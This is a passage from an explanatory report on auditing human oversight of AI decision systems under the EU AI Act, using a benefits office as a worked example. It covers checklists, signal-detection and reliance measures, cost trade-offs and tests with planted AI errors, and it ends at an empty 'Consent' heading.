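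The stricter reading is hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and courts have ways to prove some of these, such as intent, but automation bias is difficult to prove after the fact. Suppose a caseworker approves a wrongful refusal. She may have trusted the system too much, misread a payslip, or been ready to refuse the application without any recommendation. One decision is rarely enough to show which of these happened. An experiment that re-enacted the office's process could help, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it would probably cost too much and take too long for a court case.

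They also doubt that a standard psychological test will solve the problem soon. The nearest precedent, the Implicit Association Test, is meant to measure unconscious bias, but psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, such as what the overseers were told and how quickly they decided.

Even experts may not know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider sets a fairness benchmark that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system misses the benchmark. With so few applicants, the figure means little, since selecting one more woman would have raised it to 100%. The employer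 might still look at the applications and judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. So an overseer who accepts the list may be showing automation bias or using her judgement.

The split between provider and deployer makes enforcement harder still. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, most of the training and whether anyone holds overseers to account for their decisions. If the provider writes an excellent warning about automation bias and the deployer then cuts the time per file from six minutes to two, it is not obvious which of them has failed.

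Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, also obliges deployers to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes. No court has tested this, because the duties don't apply yet. Until one does, the provider and the office could each pass an audit of their own duties while the caseworkers keep accepting whatever the system recommends.

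A checklist item about awareness can also favor the wrong measures. It gives no credit for a lighter workload, which may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. And it gives a provider that wants to look compliant an incentive to make its system cast doubt on its own output. Caseworkers might then overturn too many correct recommendations, which would harm the office and its applicants.

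Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect little willingness to require something so expensive. Their alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. So even these critics of the awareness duty accept checklists, provided the items are based on evidence.

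### What checklists do well

Checklists are good at finding missing preconditions for oversight. If caseworkers can't open the applicant's documents, or need a supervisor's signature that never comes, an auditor can tell that oversight is failing without running a test. An attentive auditor with a checklist could have found most of what went wrong in the Polish job centres by looking at workloads and talking to the advisers.

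The ICO's recruitment work also supports this. It found that not all employers had completed a full data protection impact assessment, and many of the assessments it reviewed fell short of the legal minimum. Most of the privacy information it saw was too vague to tell candidates how employers used their data. Anyone who can compare a document with a list of requirements can find gaps like these. (The ICO also found that many employers already had procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which it considers a good basis to build on.)

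An auditor therefore learns more from a failed item than from a passed one. Suppose that 40 out of 100 offices have oversight that works, and that all 40 pass a checklist of true preconditions. Of the other 60 offices, 15 fail. The auditor has found a definite problem in 15 offices without running any tests. But 85 offices pass, and only 40 of them, or 47%, have oversight that works, which is only slightly higher than the 40% among all offices. A more demanding checklist that failed 45 of the 60 would raise the figure to 73%. These numbers are invented, and an auditor would have to test some of the passing offices to learn how often a passing office has oversight that works.

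Checklists also let a regulator compare duties across offices, for example by checking fifty benefits offices against the same 40 items to see which have no one responsible for stopping the system. Test results are harder to compare, because one office's errors may be much easier to spot than another's.

Small organisations can use checklists too. A town with two caseworkers who handle 83 files each would see about eight wrong recommendations a month at the same error rate. The town may have no psychologist and no budget for a study, but it can work through a clear list in an afternoon. A list with pass marks would also give small firms the concrete standards that Langer and colleagues find lacking.

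Finally, a completed checklist leaves a record. If the office signs a statement that caseworkers have ten minutes per file and later cuts this to four, it can't easily claim after a scandal that four minutes was always the plan. The experts whom Laux and Ruschemeier expect to testify in court would need this kind of document. But *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. An entry with the recommendation, the decision and the time doesn't show whether the caseworker had the payslips open.

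### Which criticisms apply to every checklist

Much of the criticism applies only to poor checklists. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many of the tools organisations use to check their duties under the Act stop where compliance starts to require a lot of evidence, including evidence on human oversight. Only five of the tools covered the deployer's obligations in Article 26. An auditor can fix these gaps by adding items and naming the evidence for each. An auditor can also fix vague wording, items that rely on the manual's description of overrides, and lists that cover training but not workloads and targets. An auditor could have asked about Robodebt's targets and the Polish managers' ban on overrides.

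Green's objection is harder to answer because it applies even to an office that does everything on the list. A rested, well-trained caseworker with plenty of time may still miss a wrong recommendation if it looks plausible, or if the mistake comes from a database she can't see. Adding items about her working conditions won't show whether she catches these errors. An auditor could add the item "caseworkers caught at least 40 of last month's 50 wrong recommendations", but to tick it, someone would have to find the wrong recommendations and count how many the caseworkers caught, and that count would be the proof.

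The risk that a pass lends false legitimacy depends partly on how the auditor words the result. An auditor who writes "human oversight is effective" claims more than a checklist can support. The auditor could accurately write that the office has the arrangements oversight needs but that the audit did not examine whether caseworkers catch errors, though an office manager may be less willing to publish that wording.

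## How to measure an overseer's performance

A caseworker who overrode every recommendation would catch every wrong one, so an auditor has to measure how caseworkers treat correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest treating this as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. In the benefits office, each file leaves a caseworker more or less suspicious of the recommendation. Wrong recommendations tend to look more suspicious, perhaps because a payslip doesn't match the stated income. But a correct recommendation can look suspicious if the file is messy, and a tidy file can hide a wrong one. The caseworker overrides the recommendation when her suspicion passes some threshold.

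Her results therefore depend on how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones (her sensitivity) and how suspicious she must be before she acts (her response criterion). Access to the applicant's documents might improve her sensitivity. A ten-field override form would probably raise her response criterion, so she would let more errors through even though she could spot them as well as before.

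Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors too, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before scoring the overseer. Suppose a caseworker overrides a refusal because the system refuses too many single parents. She has caught an error if the standard compares refusal rates between groups, but she may have overturned a correct recommendation if the standard is only whether this applicant met the rules.

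### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Suppose the caseworkers again catch 30 of the month's 50 wrong recommendations but also reject 95 of the 950 correct ones. Suppose too that the auditor knows the correct decision for every file, which is rarely true in a real office.

| | Caseworker overrides | Caseworker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 30 (caught errors) | 20 (missed errors) | 50 |
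| Recommendation is correct | 95 (false overrides) | 855 (correct acceptances) | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject: 30/50, or 60%. The false override rate, F, is the share of correct recommendations they reject: 95/950, or 10%. The override rate is the share of all recommendations they reject: 125/1,000, or 12.5%.

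How much people rely on an AI system is a separate question from how good their decisions are, but according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, researchers often conflate the two. If a system makes 50 errors and an overseer overrides 125 of its decisions, the final number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 75 to 175, depending on how many of the 50 errors were among those overridden.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", and the response criterion, c, both come from H and F:

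d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the office, z(0.60) is 0.2533 and z(0.10) is −1.2816, so d' is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51.

If d' is zero, a caseworker rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so her overrides are no better than random. A d' of 1.53 means that a caseworker who saw one wrong and one correct recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time. A positive c means she is reluctant to override. If c were zero, the share of wrong recommendations she accepts would equal the share of correct ones she rejects.

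The formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong recommendations and one for correct ones, but real errors may not fit this pattern. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations contradict a payslip in the file, and the other 20 come from a faulty database that caseworkers can't see. The caseworkers catch 28 of the visible errors and two of the hidden ones. The overall d' is still 1.53, but it is about 2.8 for the visible errors and zero for the hidden ones, which caseworkers reject no more often than correct recommendations. More training would help little here, because the caseworkers need access to the database. These figures are therefore worth calculating separately for each type of error.

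The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%. A caseworker who catches all four wrong files she sees in a month has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Statisticians have standard corrections for this, but four files are still too few to judge anyone's performance.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how a threshold can move without any visible change in accuracy. The paper analyses results from 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations had a lower threshold than people working alone, so they needed less evidence to say the theme was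 present.

The "signal" in this experiment was a theme in the words rather than an error by the AI system, so c here doesn't measure willingness to override. An auditor who reports d' and c has to say what counts as a signal. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their participants were lay people recruited online. The only evidence for this conclusion is that participants who knew more about the task had similar thresholds to the rest.

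### What the mistakes cost

If each caught error leads to a correct decision and each false override to a wrong one, the office sends out 20 + 95 = 115 wrong decisions. Without the caseworkers it would have sent out 50. (When the choice is only to grant or refuse, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it. When caseworkers set an amount of money, they may replace one wrong figure with another, so the auditor should also count how many caught errors end up corrected.)

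Review more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, so by that measure the office would do better without it. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, review cuts the total harm by 41%, from 50 × 10 = 500 to 20 × 10 + 95 × 1 = 295. The break-even ratio is 95/30, so review reduces total harm only if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false override.

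An auditor can't say whether this oversight works without stating how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. It is best to set that ratio before seeing the results, since anyone who sets it afterwards can pick a value that produces the verdict they want.

The ratio also needs a justification, because a missed error and a false override both end in a wrong letter to an applicant. Ten to one could be reasonable if all 50 wrong recommendations were to refuse people entitled to support and all 95 false overrides granted money to people who weren't. Someone wrongly refused can lose their home, whereas the office may be able to recover an overpayment. But if just 23 of the 95 false overrides turned a correct grant into a refusal, and each of those also cost 10, the total would be 502 and review would no longer have a benefit. So costs should depend on what happens to the applicant,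 and the auditor should count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately.

Costs also determine how willing caseworkers should be to override. On the theory's assumptions, the cheapest threshold is

c = ln(r)/d'

where ln is the natural logarithm and r is the number of correct recommendations times the cost of a false override, divided by the number of wrong recommendations times the cost of a missed error. With the ten-to-one ratio, r is 950/500 = 1.9 and the cheapest c is about 0.42. The caseworkers' actual threshold of 0.51 is close to this, and moving it would save almost nothing. If both mistakes cost the same, r is 19 and the cheapest c is about 1.92. Here are three groups of caseworkers with nearly the same sensitivity (d' is between 1.5 and 1.6) but different thresholds:

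| Caseworkers | Errors caught (of 50) | False overrides (of 950) | Wrong decisions | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant to override (c about 1.95) | 6 | 3 | 47 | 443 |
| As observed (c about 0.51) | 30 | 95 | 115 | 295 |
| Quick to override (c about −0.24) | 42 | 285 | 293 | 365 |

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the very reluctant caseworkers have about the best threshold for people with their sensitivity, even though they catch only six errors and an auditor might well accuse them of automation bias. Their reviews still reduce the number of wrong decisions only from 50 to 47. When errors are rare, a modest ability to spot them helps very little unless missing one is much worse than a false alarm. To make substantially fewer mistakes of both kinds, the office has to raise d', for example with better documents or more time per file.

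### What the caseworker would have decided alone

The two-by-two table doesn't distinguish a caseworker whom the system misled from one who would have made the same mistake without it. To tell them apart, the auditor has to ask the caseworker to read the file and record a decision, then show her the system's recommendation and ask her to decide again.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures that use both decisions:

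- **Relative AI reliance:** Of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI system was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** Of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI system was wrong, the share in which she kept the right answer.

Both leave out cases where the first judgment and the advice agree, because it is then impossible to tell which of them the person relied on. Suppose the benefits office collects first judgments on its 1,000 files:

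| First judgment | Recommendation | Files | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong | Right | 190 | 95 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 95/190, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 30/40, or 75%. The final decisions are the same as before, with 20 missed errors and 95 false overrides, but the auditor can now explain them better. In ten of the 20 missed errors, the caseworker had the right answer and changed it after seeing the system's recommendation. In the other ten, her initial answer was already wrong. Changing how the screen presents the recommendation might help with the first ten, while the other ten probably call for training or better evidence. In all 95 false overrides, a caseworker kept her own wrong answer.

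In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, received AI advice and could then change their answers. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, people who were initially right kept their answer about 72% of the time when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance), but people who were initially wrong switched to the right answer only about 30% of the time when the AI was right (relative AI reliance). An auditor who checked only for automation bias would have missed how often people ignored good advice.

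Asking overseers to judge a case before they see the AI system's answer can affect how well they detect its errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them recorded their own answer before they saw the AI system's. In the last part of the experiment, when the system was always wrong, this half classified 52% of the sounds correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The reason is unclear. If the office's caseworkers normally see the recommendation first, a test that initially hides it differs somewhat from their usual work. One solution is to test some caseworkers in the usual order and compare their detection rates with those of the rest.

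Researchers haven't agreed on a standard set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, ten reported relative AI reliance, and only eight reported how often people rejected correct advice. Nearly all the experiments also asked participants about attitudes such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis point out that people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. A staff survey is therefore no substitute for scoring decisions. An auditor can avoid most of the dispute over measures by recording whether the overseer's first judgment, the AI's recommendation and the final decision were each right or wrong, and publishing the counts for all eight combinations. Readers can then calculate whichever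 measure they prefer.

A single summary figure can be misleading. One common score is the share of cases in which a person either follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. The caseworkers score 88.5% on this, but someone who accepted every recommendation unread would score 95%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised a score of this kind by two to four percentage points but did not clearly help people catch errors. When the AI system was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

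Agreement rates have a similar problem. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI system up to 81% of the time, but its influence on the quality of their decisions varied widely. High agreement may mean that the system persuaded people or that they already had the same answer.

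### Comparing with the system and the person alone

Whether 115 wrong decisions is a good result depends on the alternative. An auditor can compare the results of the caseworkers and the system together with those of the system alone, or with those of the caseworkers alone, taken from their first judgments. Suppose, as before, that the system's errors are all wrongful refusals, the caseworkers' other mistakes are all wrongful grants, and a wrongful refusal is ten times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

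| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Wrong decisions | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Caseworkers alone | 10 | 190 | 200 | 290 |
| Caseworkers and system together | 20 | 95 | 115 | 295 |

The caseworkers and the system together make fewer wrong decisions than the caseworkers alone, but more than the system alone. Costs are much lower than when the system works alone, but no lower than when the caseworkers do. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the combination outperforms both, so the office doesn't meet that standard on either measure.

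That is a demanding standard. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the combination either does better than the AI system alone or does no worse than the unassisted person. Their heart-sound experiment shows how much the choice matters. When the system was right 90% of the time, participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so the system alone would have done better. As the experimenters made the system less reliable, participants did better than the system but worse than they had without its help. In those three later stages, when the system was right 60%, 50% and 0% of the time, the result was a success against one baseline and a failure against the other. (The unassisted baseline comes only from the half who recorded a first answer.)

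The right baseline depends on what the auditor wants to decide. The auditor should compare the combination of caseworkers and system with the system alone to find out whether the caseworkers' review protects applicants from the system's errors, and with the caseworkers alone to find out whether the office should use the system at all. The caseworkers' first judgments may understate what they can do alone, because people may not try as hard when they know a recommendation is coming.

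The mix of cases also affects the baselines. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI system that was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews on which it was wrong half the time, so the system alone scored 50% in their experiment. An auditor who adds errors to a test should apply the measured detection and false override rates to the office's real mix of 50 wrong and 950 correct recommendations before comparing totals.

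When a person and an AI system together do worse than they could, the method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) can help explain why. Its baseline is the better of the results that the person and the system achieve alone. Its benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first judgment and the system's advice, making the best use of the available information. The method splits the shortfall from this benchmark into loss from relying on the system too much or too little, and loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

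In the office, caseworkers' first judgments differ from the system's recommendations on 230 files. The system is right on 190 of these (83%), but caseworkers side with it on only 105 (46%). If the files always contain enough information to settle a disagreement, the ideal decision-maker makes only ten mistakes, on the files where both the caseworker and the system are wrong. Someone who sided with the system on only 105 files but chose them perfectly would make 95 mistakes. The caseworkers make 115, which is 105 more than the ideal. Of these avoidable mistakes, 85 come from relying on the system too little and 20 from choosing the wrong files on which to side with it.

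With the ten-to-one ratio, however, the loss from choosing the wrong files is 110, while the loss from relying on the system too little is still 85. The costs thus affect the diagnosis as well as the verdict. Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two problems. People who misjudge the system's overall accuracy may need to see its accuracy figures, while people who can't tell which cases it gets wrong may need better information on the screen or a stronger incentive to think about each case.

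### Systems that keep running

Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between the first sign of a problem and the possible failure limits what an overseer can do. A benefits application can wait while a caseworker reads it, but a driverless shuttle keeps moving while its remote overseer decides what to do, so detecting the problem is useful only if she can act in time.

For such systems, the auditor should measure the time to intervene, from the first sign of the fault until the intervention takes effect. It helps to record when the overseer notices the fault, when she acts and when the system responds. If she takes eight seconds to notice the fault and one to press the button, making the button quicker to press won't save much time.

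The auditor should also measure how often the system reaches a safe state before harm occurs. Article 14 mentions a halt in a safe state, but what is safe depends on the system and the situation. For example, a stopped shuttle is probably safe at the kerb but not on a railway crossing.

Suppose an auditor stages 20 faults in a simulator, each of which leads to a collision after ten seconds unless the shuttle stops. The overseer presses the stop button in 17 runs, and the shuttle stops within ten seconds in 14 of them. In two of those 14 it stops on a railway crossing, so the success rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The median time to intervene in the 17 runs where she acted might be six seconds, which seems fast enough but leaves out the three runs where she never acted. The auditor should therefore report the median along with the number of runs in which she intervened too late or not at all.

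The test also needs runs in which nothing is wrong. An overseer who stops the shuttle at every shadow would do very well on the staged faults, but she would strand passengers and might cause accidents behind it. Her unnecessary stops are equivalent to the caseworkers' false overrides, and the auditor has to decide how heavily to count them too.

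## Testing overseers with planted errors

To work out a detection rate, an auditor needs files whose correct decisions are already known. The office's 50 wrong recommendations arrive unlabelled, but the auditor can create planted errors, which are wrong AI outputs inserted on purpose to see whether an overseer catches them. Several regulators' lists already suggest some form of this. The EDPS's list includes inserted anomalies, and the ICO's includes "mystery shopping". The clause on testing for automation bias in prEN 18229-3 may also suggest it.

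### Building the errors

The auditor starts by listing the ways in which the system fails. The provider's instructions should describe some of them. Successful appeals and complaints will reveal others, and so will the caseworkers. For each type of failure, the auditor then writes a wrong recommendation and records the correct decision along with the evidence for it. At the benefits office, the list might begin like this:

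| How the system fails | Planted recommendation | Correct decision | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads yearly profit as monthly income | Refuse a self-employed cleaner | Grant in full | The tax return |
| It overlooks a document | Refuse someone who has just lost a job | Grant in full | The dismissal letter |
| It misses a second income | Grant the full amount | Grant a reduced amount | A bank statement |
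| It uses an outdated address register | Refuse because a partner earns too much | Grant in full | Nothing in the file, only a phone call |

The last type belongs in the test, but the auditor should score it separately, because nobody could spot it from the file.

Making a convincing error takes some care. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built flawed clinical notes to test AI models that check such notes. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. An auditor could easily make the first mistake by deleting an applicant's disability from the system's summary but leaving it in the explanation further down the screen.

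The outputs that are supposed to be correct need checking too. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, though the models may have been too strict, as no human reviewed those counts. If a "correct" recommendation in the office's test is really wrong, a caseworker who notices and rejects it will be wrongly marked as making a false override. The office can guard against this by having two experienced people who aren't taking part decide every test file separately, and dropping the files on which they disagree.

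Software can do some of this checking when the AI's output is computer code. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted bugs in AI-generated programs for a university course. Their system first ran each program against a set of hidden tests. If the program passed, an AI model wrote five versions with a bug, and students got the first version that ran but failed the tests. If none qualified, they got the correct program. The benefits office could similarly run each planted recommendation about its income rule through a simple calculator to confirm that it is wrong. A calculator can't check judgments such as whether someone has looked hard enough for a job, but files that depend on such judgments are poor material for planted errors anyway.

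Omissions, where the system leaves out something important, are also worth planting. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. People may not share this weakness, but an auditor can't find out from a test that contains only inserted mistakes.

### Running and scoring the test

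The auditor mixes the planted errors with correct recommendations, preferably at close to the usual error rate of 5%, since people may behave differently when errors are more common. The order should be random and differ between caseworkers, so that they can't warn each other which files contain errors. Supervisors shouldn't know where the errors are, because they might reveal this to the caseworkers.

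Everything else should stay as it normally is, including the screen, the time per file, the monthly target and the ten-field override form. If an auditor gives the caseworkers a quiet room and twenty minutes per file, the test will show what they can do under good conditions. That could be useful for comparison, but it doesn't measure the oversight applicants normally get.

The first thing to score is whether each caseworker accepted or rejected each recommendation, which gives the detection rate and the false override rate. The auditor should also record:

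- the reason she gave for rejecting it;
- the decision she chose instead;
- whether she reported the problem, and to whom;
- how long she took and which documents she opened.

Suppose each of the twelve caseworkers gets ten planted errors, which makes 120 chances to catch one. They reject 72, a detection rate of 60%. But they choose the correct amount on only 54 of those files, and on six of the 54 they give a reason unrelated to the planted error. They report only six errors to anyone. The office now knows that its caseworkers fix 45% of the errors, some of them by luck, and that the provider would rarely hear about a fault that affects hundreds of applicants.

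Auditors also need a rule for what counts as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with trainee doctors, counted a response to wrong AI advice as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong answer. At the benefits office, this rule would count a caseworker who accepts the system's wrong refusal, but not one who rejects it and then miscalculates the payment, even though both applicants get a wrong letter.

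Records of where people looked can help explain why they missed something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists looked less closely at cases where the AI system had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. An office is unlikely to buy eye trackers, but its software may be able to log whether a caseworker opened the payslips.

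The test ends with a debrief. The auditor shows caseworkers which errors they caught and missed, and asks how they reached their decisions and whether any file looked like a test. Some misses will turn out to be the auditor's fault, for instance because a scanned letter was illegible. The auditor should then delete the test decisions from the office's statistics and from any data sent back to the provider for training, since the system could otherwise be trained on the planted errors.

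### Test environments and live use

AESIA's "forced error" mode is one way to run such a test. The provider builds it into the system, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later to train staff. In AESIA's example, a system that proposes family aid might, in this mode, propose an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

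AESIA says the mode should work only in test environments, with data and cases like those in production, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. In its other example, the mode proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and a doctor has to catch it. If the doctor missed the error in live use, a patient might inject that dose.

A separate environment lets the auditor plant even the most dangerous errors. The auditor can also easily measure false overrides, because every file has a known answer. But the caseworkers know that no real applicant is waiting. Some will try harder than usual because someone is watching, and others will try less because nothing depends on the result. One short session also can't show how they do routine work months later.

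Airports have long done the opposite. In threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's real bag. This usually happens with 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the item is fictional. If it is, she checks the scan again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. If it isn't, someone searches the bag. The system also shows her a message when she misses a fictional item.

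A miss does no direct harm because the weapon was never in the bag. The method can therefore run during every shift for years and pick up changes that a short test would not. For example, the Swiss airport security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of projection data that tracked the share of fictional threats screeners detected. When workload was high, that share dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on.

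Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores predict how well screeners find real items. They compared 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study they cite, from 2017, found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

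However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. They found 79% of these, a lower rate than for fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% on fictional items shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. They suggest using the scores to compare screeners or time periods instead. An auditor at the benefits office should likewise be careful about treating the detection rate for planted errors as the rate for real ones.

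The airport also couldn't measure false alarms. Its system counted only how many bags screeners rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues point to a variant that solves this by showing scans of entire prepared bags between the real ones. Some prepared bags contain nothing dangerous, so rejecting one of these harmless bags is clearly a false alarm.

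(The screeners weren't overseeing an AI system, as the machines in the study had no automatic detection of explosives. The results are therefore evidence about testing people with planted items in live work, and they have no direct bearing on automation bias.)

The benefits office can't copy threat image projection exactly, because a wrong refusal would go out to a real applicant if the caseworker approved it, whereas a fictional gun just disappears from the scan. The software would have to hold the letter, tell the caseworker that the recommendation was planted, and show her the real one. Even then, the wrong recommendation could influence her second decision, so it would be better to pass the file to a colleague.

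Fictional applicants are safer to use than real ones. The auditor can check their files in advance and include correct recommendations in some of them, to measure how often caseworkers wrongly override the system. The office would need to make sure that no money is paid to fictional applicants and that somebody answers when a caseworker calls the number in the file. Caseworkers would also spend time on these files while real applicants wait.

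An office that used the forced error mode in either of these ways would go against AESIA's advice to keep it out of live use. That advice makes sense for an insulin pump. But if an office has shown that its software reliably stops planted decisions before they take effect, the advice seems too broad for a benefits application, which can wait a day. An office that can't show this should use the mode only in the test environment.

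Live tests can also make people less alert to real problems. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them there was no projection. Similarly, a caseworker who only ever catches planted errors could come to assume that a case is free of errors unless the auditor planted one. To counter this, airports keep running covert tests with real items, and the office could tell caseworkers about real errors their colleagues have caught.

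### Radiologists, physicians and students

An early experiment with planted AI errors shows how large the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard breast-imaging scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

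| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale. An auditor should therefore plant errors in both directions, since caseworkers may question a wrongful grant more readily than a wrongful refusal. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, the team suggested showing users how confident the system is and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

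The percentages shouldn't be applied to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than the 5% at the benefits office. The experiment also compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, so the drop from about 80% doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have read those mammograms unaided.

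*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once conventionally and once with AI findings. Where the AI system had flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only a few readers, so this is weak evidence that experience protects people, but the comparison does tie the change in the inexperienced readers' ratings more directly to the AI findings.

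More recent tests use AI-written text. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the drafts with errors on average and that only one physician dealt with all four. Still, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors, unlike the AI models.

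Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft entirely unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. So at least four physicians edited each wrong draft but left the error in. An auditor who counted edits as evidence of oversight would have given them credit. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits office might correct the spelling of an applicant's name in a wrongful refusal but let the refusal stand.

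The code experiment by Pădurean and colleagues is much larger, with 917 students on an introductory programming course in Auckland. The students knew the AI system was likely to make mistakes, but not which bugs were planted. When the first program they received contained a planted bug, their next attempt solved the problem 90% of the time, compared with 51% for bugs the AI system had made itself. Students who edited the code by hand typically changed four characters to deal with a planted bug and 24 to deal with a natural one.

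These students also saw which tests the program failed, so the experiment measures whether they could repair a bug they knew existed. That is easier than the caseworkers' job. As Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't prove that planted bugs are inherently easier to fix, because they planted bugs only after a student's prompt had produced a working program, while natural bugs often came from a misunderstanding of the task.

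If the office's planted errors are single wrong numbers in otherwise perfect recommendations, caseworkers may catch most of them and still miss the system's real errors, which tend to occur in cases with confusing files. Altered copies of real past errors, taken from appeals the applicants won, would make a fairer test.

### Consent

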